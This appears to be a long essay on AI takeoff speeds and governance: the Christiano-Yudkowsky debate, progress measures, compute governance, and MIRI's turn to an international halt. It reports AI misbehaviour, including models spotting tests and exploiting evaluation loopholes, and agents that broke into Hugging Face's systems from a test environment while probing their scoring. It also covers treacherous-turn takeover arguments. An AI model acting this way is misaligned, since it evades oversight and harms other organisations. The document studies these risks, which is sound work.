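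Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. He stressed that AI would transform the world sooner in this scenario than in a fast takeoff, where weaker AI has little effect until a powerful system arrives.

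The three most influential definitions don't match:

| | Slow or soft | Fast or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | AGIs far outgrow people, but slowly enough for people to keep correcting them | An AGI controls the world within a few years or less |
| Bostrom | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes first |

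Someone could therefore move from Bostrom's view to Christiano's and still expect what the 2014 survey called a hard takeoff. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of how growing computing power would affect AI. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. People have called this a slow takeoff, but Davidson considers that a misnomer.

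Christiano's central argument is that before anybody builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. If a company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it.

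The main historical argument against Christiano's view is human evolution. Human brains differ little from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build power stations, so a small change in design seems to have produced a huge jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A trait that is not being optimised can change abruptly, whereas engineers try to make every version of an AI system as useful as they can. If some ingredient of general intelligence is very valuable, they will use even slow or expensive early versions of it.

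He wrote that in a slow takeoff, it would become obvious well before any catastrophe that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would have time to understand and respond. But the process would take only a few years, and "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". He himself thus connected a slower takeoff to the need for governance, more clearly than anyone else in the debate.

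At about the same time, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, also went through the classic arguments step by step. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he found very little detailed writing on existential accidents beyond the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and few sceptics of the classic arguments who had explained where they thought those arguments went wrong. He found some newer arguments plausible but fragile, because nobody had yet developed them at length.

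In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) described how most of Bostrom's argument rests on the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without a jump, one system is less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, people can learn from trial and error, and a treacherous turn is less likely. He found that some newer writers, including Christiano, had dropped this assumption but still saw misaligned AI as the source of risk. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values, none of which requires a jump or an alignment failure. Adamczewski thought the risks raised by this second group were rarely existential in scale.

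*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replied that the basic assumptions had not changed and researchers had only become less confident in one specific, discontinuous kind of takeoff. That seems closer to the truth for people like Christiano, who still expected extremely rapid change. In an online discussion of his essay, he put 70% on a slow takeoff and 30% on a fast one. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, put 30% on slow and 70% on fast.

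### What Yudkowsky and Christiano held to in 2021

Yudkowsky replied at length to Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it. He accepted that weaker systems come before stronger ones, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology would have anything like 95% of the effect. In his argument, an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing wrong, because they would catch it, while an AI that could hide all of them could do wrong undetected. A small increase in ability would therefore change the AI's behaviour completely.

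He also compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, one initial improvement produces 10 in total, and at 0.99 it produces 100. At 1 or above, the series never ends. A smooth rise in this number therefore has a sudden result, and an AI might go from mediocre to very good at self-improvement in only a month, or even an hour.

Christiano thought such a rise would be visible in advance. He asked when AI would double the speed of AI research as a whole, allowing for everything that slows research down. If the first doubling took a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three, and the series, continued indefinitely, would add up to two years. Christiano's smooth process therefore also ends very fast, but after a long period in which people can see what is happening. He argued that if an AI could explode in power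 in a day, an AI that could do it in a month should have existed years earlier and exploded first.

They also disagreed about whether economic growth would provide a warning. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep AI from raising output much, since a vaccine that takes a day to design still takes years to approve. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. Kokotajlo also argued that output is a poor measure of takeoff, because people might lose control well before growth accelerated. Both sides expected explosive growth eventually, but they disagreed about how much AI would change the economy before then.

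Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed past events as victories without making predictions beforehand. The exchange produced one clear bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the terms, which granted Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if it happened, meaning that the result would favour his view by two to one. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that systems from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. OpenAI said its model was not built specifically for the competition. The result is some evidence for Yudkowsky, but a two-to-one result on one question can't settle a disagreement this wide, and the question was more about how soon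 an ability arrives than how suddenly.

### The record to late 2026

The two men's other forecasts had mixed results. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars a year before takeoff, which Yudkowsky said his model practically ruled out. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year. That is not yet trillions, and much of it goes on buildings and chips, but it is closer to what Christiano expected than to a world in which one small project surprises everyone. Christiano also expected competitors to erode the chip-maker Nvidia's lead, but Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year before.

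The best-known direct measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR then corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute, give a doubling time of about four months, so progress on these tasks has still sped up.

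The measure requires success only half the time, which is a generous standard. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The measure is also limited by the range of METR's tasks. METR rated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026, and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore can't show whether the trend has steepened since, which is what takeoff forecasters most want to know.

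Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one index, and models have not yet reached its ceiling. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch says the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It has kept rising at roughly that rate, from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. In a self-reinforcing takeoff, the score should rise faster and faster, but so far its growth has sped up once and then stayed roughly steady.

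An index like this has no natural unit, so a straight line doesn't necessarily mean that practical progress was constant. Still, spending grew enormously while the slope stayed the same. In terms of Bostrom's model, this suggests that the difficulty of improving AI has been rising roughly as fast as the effort, as in the first row of the table of three cases. It is unclear whether that will continue once AI supplies most of the effort.

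Developers say AI already does a growing share of their research and development. Anthropic (2026) said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figures come from ratings that Anthropic made with its own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In an independent test that Kirgis and colleagues published in July, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results.

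These reports are compatible with the steady index. Under the rule that Sotala and Yampolskiy used for human bottlenecks, automating a share of the work can at most multiply its speed by one divided by the share left over. If AI did 26% of the research instantly, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% 100 times. Because people supervise the AI's 26%, the real speedup must be smaller than 1.35 times, which is hard to detect in an index that already rises by about 15 points a year. So the lack of visible acceleration in 2026 is to be expected whether the takeoff will be slow or fast.

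Christiano's answer to this kind of arithmetic was that by the time people dropped out of a process entirely, they would have been improving its output only modestly, so removing them would change little. The arithmetic assumes a fixed list of tasks that all have to get done, but people can reorganise research around the tasks that AI does well. As more of AI research is automated, it should become clearer whether the fixed list or the reorganisation describes it better. Bengio and colleagues accordingly think that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

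### What would a slow takeoff change?

Even if everyone had become certain of a soft takeoff, only one of the 2014 survey's two objections to integration would have disappeared. The other, that integration needs safe AGIs as enforcers, would remain. More time might help researchers build them, but it wouldn't guarantee success.

A slower takeoff also creates a problem, which the survey mentions. Many AGIs from many makers would compete, and those "least burdened" by goals such as respect for human values might win. In a fast takeoff, a safe AI that came first would only have to stop people from building a dangerous one, whereas in a slow takeoff a safe AI would have to keep up with dangerous ones already at work. When a reader put this to Christiano, he agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier.

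Integration needs a balance of power, and the speed of takeoff matters less. Hanson suggested that AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years, which is much faster than Christiano's slow takeoff. He still thought that law and property could manage the change, because he expected many participants, none of them far ahead. The relevant change of mind was therefore about whether one project would leap ahead of all the others, which is the part of Bostrom's picture that Christiano most directly argues against.

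The explanation is even weaker for regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy's support for it did not depend on a soft takeoff. A slower takeoff would ease their worry that governments would start too late, but not their other doubts, such as those about verification and arms races. Expecting a slower takeoff might even weaken the demand for regulation. One reader of Christiano's essay admitted to having associated slow takeoff with the usual institutions being able to handle it.

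Policy can also affect the speed of takeoff. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused for some time to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. If one government or company suddenly dropped a ban on such use, several years of progress might happen at once. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to hold back automated research temporarily.

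A gradual picture of AI risk does make societal responses look more necessary in one respect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, a sudden disaster caused by an extremely powerful AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust over time, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. This requires no takeoff, and even a perfectly obedient superintelligence that arrived at the end would come too late to prevent the collapse. For someone who expects this, institutions are both what is at risk and the means of protection. This case for societal responses rests on a different account of the danger. Belief in a slow takeoff made that account easier to take seriously but was not its source.

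### Which came first?

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Dafoe first drafted his research agenda for AI governance in July 2017, seven months before Christiano published his essay. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman dates from 2013 and assumes that the first AI decides everything, which is the purest form of the fast-takeoff view. Bostrom devotes a chapter to races and collaboration in the same book where he calls a slow takeoff improbable. So several of the founding arguments for governance came from people who took a fast takeoff seriously, or were at least compatible with one.

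However, a belief can predate the essay that presents it. Hanson had made the gradualist case ten years earlier, and some of Christiano's first readers said they already knew his view. Dafoe may have heard it too. The published record doesn't rule out that conversations about this view shaped the early agenda, but it gives no reason to think they did.

Expectations of a slower takeoff fit the timing of the field's development after 2018 much better. Christiano's account of failure without a sudden takeover came a year after his essay, Adamczewski noticed the change of arguments two months later, and in 2020 Dafoe gave the ecology and general-purpose-technology pictures equal standing with superintelligence. Most of the researchers surveyed that August had come to think a sudden takeover by a superintelligence less likely. This change probably widened the range of problems people thought governance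 should cover and made more researchers willing to work on them.

The expectation of a slower takeoff explains little about governments' responses. None of the duties in the EU's AI Act or the American state laws depends on a particular view of takeoff, and a legislator could support them all without having heard of the debate.

### When a fast takeoff looked likelier again

If people had taken up governance because they expected a slow takeoff, their support should have weakened once a fast one seemed more likely. The year 2026 offers a rough test. In May, according to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

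Support did not weaken among these people. Amodei made that remark in an essay that called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and slowing development, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation the same month. The clearest retreat of the year was Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Anthropic's reason was competition from less careful rivals, which would have applied in a slow takeoff too.

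The test has weaknesses. The Hugging Face break-in in July would have raised support for regulation whatever people thought about takeoff. Company executives may also have commercial reasons for welcoming rules. And it isn't certain that most people came to think a fast takeoff more likely, because Epoch's index kept the same slope, and expecting powerful AI soon is different from expecting it to improve suddenly once it arrives. Clark's forecast is mainly about when it will arrive. A better test would be to ask the same researchers every year how fast they expect takeoff to be and which policies they support, and see whether their answers change together.

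## Did they return because AI systems turned out different from what was imagined?

Anyone can compare the AI that researchers imagined before 2014 with the systems companies have built since, although nobody can yet check forecasts about takeoff. The imagined and actual systems differ in how they acquire their behaviour and how much hardware they take to build, and both differences matter to regulators.

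### The machine in the early surveys

Much of the literature that Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed concerns an agent whose programmers write its goals. Many proposals express those goals as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the agent can choose the action with the best expected score. Sotala and Yampolskiy also repeat Yudkowsky's distinction between technical failures, in which the designers misunderstand how their own code works, and philosophical failures, in which the code works as intended but the designers intended the wrong thing. In both cases, somebody wrote the goals down and could in principle find the mistake.

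The survey treats hardware as plentiful and software as what was still missing. Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity ran from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 could do about 10^16. If 10^16 was enough, the first AGI might run on a machine that already existed. Cheap hardware might soon be able to run thousands or millions of copies, and an AGI with some money could rent more computers by the hour.

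A small group might then discover how to build AGI. That is why Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted cheap confinement software ready for a team that built one unexpectedly, and why Goertzel and Pitt could propose open-source development as an alternative to regulation. It also explains the view that AGI would be easier to hide than nuclear weapons.

No writer held every part of this picture. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected cutting-edge research to need large investments, and they mention a hope that neural networks might learn moral principles too complex for people to write down. But they distrusted training by reward because it might make an AGI behave correctly in tests without guaranteeing that it would behave safely elsewhere.

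### What companies built

Developers now rely heavily on the method that Sotala and Yampolskiy distrusted. They adjust the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until it predicts enormous amounts of text well. Then they train it further with human ratings and automated rewards. No line of code specifies the system's goals, so developers find out what it will do mostly by watching it. That makes evidence about behaviour more valuable, and people outside the company can help gather it through audits, monitoring and incident reports.

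The early hardware estimates were for running a mind, but training one turned out to take more computation. At its top speed, the fastest supercomputer of 2012 would have needed about 32 years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen specialised chips, while training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands. At 40 chips a copy, a company that trained a model on 20,000 chips could run 500 copies on those chips. The survey correctly predicted many copies, but few organisations can train the original model.

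A cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. According to Sastry and colleagues, GPT-4 was probably trained in a data centre with a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Building one can cost several billion dollars and requires permits and an allocation of power. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have since announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

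Many of these companies keep their best models on their own machines and charge customers for access. They can monitor how customers use a model, change the model, or cut off a customer's access. Drexler had proposed narrow services as a safety design, whereas these companies sell general models as services for commercial reasons. Still, a regulator can question a known company about a known product, while in the future imagined in 2014 it might have had to search for an unknown team.

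### Governing AI through chips

Compute governance means steering AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than anything else that goes into a model. They rate the inputs and the finished model as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easy it is to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
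| How easy it is to keep from others | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| How easy it is to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| How few suppliers there are | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. But anyone who has read an algorithm can pass it on. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

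Chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors that data centres use for AI. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country cut off from them could not quickly build its own. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think older equipment could produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

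Counting chips is useful because the number limits what their owner can do. Suppose each chip sustains about 5 × 10^14 operations per second during training. An owner of 20,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days, and the American threshold of 2023, which was ten times higher, in about four months. An owner of 200 chips would need more than three years to reach the European threshold. With a reliable register of chips, officials would know whom to ask about large training runs without knowing anything about the models. Cloud companies that rent out chips could also report, and officials could compare their figures with what developers declare.

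The threshold picks out a small number of developers who must then report, test or explain. It doesn't measure danger, but it spares officials the task of defining AGI.

Sastry and colleagues also describe stronger tools. Governments could give more chips to projects they consider beneficial, limit how many chips can be networked together, install hardware that lets them enforce rules remotely, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. Some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and the paper's 19 co-authors disagree about which would be desirable. They warn of threats to privacy and concentration of power, and they advise governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone.

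Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey already contained the central observation, from the writer Gwern Branwen, that a few expensive chip factories would be easy to regulate and impossible to build in secret. It appeared under relinquishment, beside Berglas's proposal to stop making more powerful hardware and destroy existing processors. Berglas later decided that his proposal could not work, and Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment proposals as a class.

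That was a fair verdict on abolishing fast computers. But Branwen's point also bears on their doubts about verifying a limit on AGI research, a connection they did not make. It would have been hard to make while ordinary computers seemed sufficient for AGI, because inspectors can use chip factories to check a limit only if AI needs many special chips. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to highlight the role of compute in governing AI.

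### Cheaper training and open models

Sastry and colleagues list several ways compute governance could fail. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody is known to have done this with an AI supercomputer. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its customers are running, and requiring its owner to report this would raise privacy concerns. Some dangerous models, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute.

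Better algorithms and cheaper hardware cause a more general problem, because the compute needed for any given ability falls over time. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take less than 10^25 after just over two years, and 10^24 after about four. The owner of 200 chips could then reproduce it in about four months. A fixed threshold would therefore cover the first developers of an ability but not later ones. To cover later developers too, officials would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring owners of ever fewer chips.

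Thresholds on training also miss part of what makes models better. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute on each answer. That compute still requires chips, so a register would still have some use even if the threshold became a poor guide.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to govern. A few dozen chips can run one copy, so officials have little hope of finding every user. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate development as well as use, because it may be too late to act once copies have spread. They add that an unreleased model could also be stolen and run.

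Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. A government that seriously wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, license releases and perhaps limit what researchers may publish. They think it would do better to spend those months and that effort on defences.

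They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Sastry and colleagues, however, devote an appendix to an analogy between compute and uranium. Each side is right about a different stage, because every bomb needs its own uranium but a model needs to be trained only once. Chips are therefore a bottleneck for whoever trains a model first, but hardly one for anyone who downloads it.

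Even a few months of delay has some value. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure. A regulator can also act on an open-weight developer before it publishes a model, because training a leading model takes a large computing cluster whether or not the company releases the weights. But a single country that allowed publication could undo the others' restraint, a long-standing worry about international agreements.

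### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They intend their view as a description of present AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect the economic effects to take decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly.

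In their main argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems the right aims. The two would instead let capability grow but keep power from growing with it. They would give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. People would audit and monitor these systems without approving every decision.

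They also doubt that alignment can be the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the customer is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training don't depend on the model making that distinction, and they also work against human fraudsters.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also argue that a machine that took every order dangerously literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

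Their policy therefore centres on resilience. They favour early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. More cautiously, they support competition and open models, though they admit these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on open weights. If a few companies controlled AI, one flaw could affect everyone who relied on the same model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

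This reverses the priorities of the 2014 survey by putting societal measures first and giving alignment a limited role. But it conflicts with much of compute governance, so the changed picture of AI supports two rival programmes. People who are most struck by the size of the data centres tend to want oversight of the few companies that run them, while people who see AI as an ordinary tool want defences spread throughout society.

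*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. It adds that some of their policies may be right precisely because AI is not normal, and so defences must not fall behind. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thinks AI is abnormal because its risks can emerge without even its developers knowing.

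In my view, the most serious difficulty is with the argument that unsafe systems would fail in minor jobs first, which assumes that performance in minor jobs is good evidence about performance in important ones. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw the same weakness in training by reward.

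### Where the older picture still holds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still inside OpenAI's test environment when the incident began, and they gained access to Hugging Face's systems without permission.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned that goal-driven AGIs would tend to break into other machines. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, which also recalls the survey's concern that a system trained on rewards would go after whatever decides the reward. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a harmless example, a program that learned to circle part of a boat-racing course, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They expect agents with this flaw to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but the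 agents of July 2026 were skilled enough to breach another company.

But the incident supports only part of the older picture. Although hundreds of agents acted together, there is no public evidence that they had aims lasting beyond the evaluation, and people could trace what they had done. An agent can seize resources for a short task without the stable, long-term goals that Bostrom's treacherous turn requires. OpenAI responded with tighter isolation and more monitoring, the kind of engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

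Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage, because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI to detect lies. The size of that advantage depends on how well people can interpret what they find. OpenAI's guideline against showing automated graders a model's written reasoning suggests the company takes the risk of disguised reasoning seriously, but it is not evidence that a model has formed a lasting plan to deceive.

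### Which responses depend on the new picture?

Compute governance depends almost entirely on AI systems having turned out different from what was imagined. If a small team could build a dangerous AGI on rented computers, a register of chips would not reveal who was doing it, and duties that apply above a compute threshold would not cover the team. Providers can monitor use only while customers run the model on the providers' machines, so monitoring ends when the weights get out.

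Audits and tests before release depend on officials being able to identify the developer and on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Rising training costs have made developers easier to identify, but test results have become less reliable as models learn to recognise tests.

The case for other responses doesn't depend on how AI systems turned out. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman makes no assumption about data centres. Public funding for safety research was the survey's top recommendation. Resilience would arguably be more valuable if AI systems had turned out as earlier imagined, since it doesn't depend on finding the developer in advance.

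Hanson's integration proposal gains less support than one might expect from how AI systems have turned out. It gives AGIs a reason to respect property and law, which makes sense only if they want things and can lose them. Existing law can hold the owner of an AI tool responsible without the tool's consent. If AI systems do become agents with their own interests, the survey's questions about enforcement and the balance of power apply again.

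The new picture of AI does not explain why researchers took up governance. Dafoe drafted his governance agenda in 2017, before Hwang's work on compute, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural argument of 2019 doesn't depend on large training runs. The new picture does help explain why governments could act after 2022 on named companies and measurable training runs, when ten years earlier they would have had to regulate a kind of research that nobody could define. Those measures would lose most of their force if training a dangerous model became cheap.

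## Why did people who expect a fast takeoff turn to policy as well?

Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that relinquishing AGI research was not viable, but some of the people who most fear a fast takeoff now want a version of it.

The idea of giving up dangerous technology was old. Samuel Butler called for a war to the death against machines in 1863, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested giving up parts of AGI research, genetics and nanotechnology. As precedents, the writer Bill McKibben cited China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries later abandoning the pesticide DDT and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither China's nor Japan's abandonment lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that DDT and the gases had reasonable substitutes,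 which AGI probably does not.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also reported two objections by the sociologist James Hughes to relinquishment, or giving up AGI research. He argued that a ban in one country only moves the work to another. He also argued that states could renounce biological weapons without giving up peaceful biology, but that AGI research has no clear line between its safe and dangerous parts. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, but worse, and that nobody had ever permanently given up a comparable general technology.

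Most of the newer proposals are for a halt that ends when some condition is met. Japan's long restriction of firearms is a better precedent for such a halt than for permanent abandonment. But Japan could maintain the restriction only while it was closed to foreign rivals, so the example also supports Hughes's first objection. The survey supported regulation, in which it included a treaty that could temporarily prohibit dangerous research.

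### How MIRI changed its strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the organisation most identified with solving the control problem first. Its chief executive explained its change of course in January 2024 (Bourgon 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran it, wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed".

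The institute spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better research plans, and made policy and communications its priority only in 2023. Bourgon explains that an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult to enforce that the institute still had more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress. It changed its mind because its hope of a technical solution in time fell further, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Its hope in persuasion also rose, because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and the majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking everyone present for their probability of doomsday.

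So losing confidence in alignment was not enough by itself to move the institute to policy. Bourgon also did not cite a change of view about takeoff. When the institute polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in nine years, but that figure does not show how fast they expected takeoff to be.

The main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If governments would not agree to that, Bourgon wanted an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Policy work seemed to him "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described the aim more bluntly as persuading the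 major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

One staff member dissented in a note to Bourgon's statement, arguing that the institute's strength was research and that it should work on safety standards and other technical support for regulators. The dissenter expected that influencing laboratories would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for major regulation. This was a fair forecast, since by late 2026 several legislatures had passed disclosure and testing laws but none had come close to requiring a halt. A reader of the statement feared that the institute would not only gain little political influence but also put people off technical research.

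The institute also set up a Technical Governance Team and, according to a member of its communications staff, was doing much less alignment research than before. In November 2025 the team published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and monitor smaller ones. The agreement would require owners of more than 16 advanced chips to keep them in monitored sites, and would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. The team acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

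### The case for an international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. It has five main steps:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training them and cannot read a system's goals from its weights.
2. Training produces goals that match the intended ones only roughly. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they invented contraception.
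3. A superintelligence could achieve almost any such goals better if it took the resources that people live on.
4. In a conflict with humanity it would win.
5. Engineers would have to get alignment right the first time, because a method that works on weak systems may fail on one strong enough to take over, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

The step about getting it right the first time applies Bostrom's treacherous turn to engineering. A fast takeoff makes this step more convincing, because developers would have less time to watch systems of intermediate strength, but the argument does not strictly depend on one.

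Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no one should build a superintelligence with present methods. They would put advanced chips under international monitoring, and suggest making it illegal to hold more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second each, eight chips would need nearly eight years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, which leaves a wide margin in case algorithms improve. They would also ban research into more efficient training. If a state built an unmonitored data centre and ignored every warning, they think other states would have to be willing to destroy it.

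The title claims near-certainty, which is hard to reach with a five-step argument. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. This barely weakens the case for a halt, since most people would not board an aircraft with even a 5% chance of crashing. The more important dispute is about the last step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that current models offer a great deal of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. The institute's answer, in Bourgon's statement, is that most alignment research avoids the core difficulties.

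The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle this. Investigators learned from it, which supports Amodei's view. But the agents were not strong enough to get away with it, so studying them is of little help in understanding a system that could.

A second objection is that threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centre to enforce the treaty could start the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The reply is that a government convinced of the danger from AI would see an unmonitored data centre as a threat to its own people too, and would rather accept inspectors than take that risk. This works only if governments agree about the danger, because a government that doubts it will see the treaty as a way to hold its country back.

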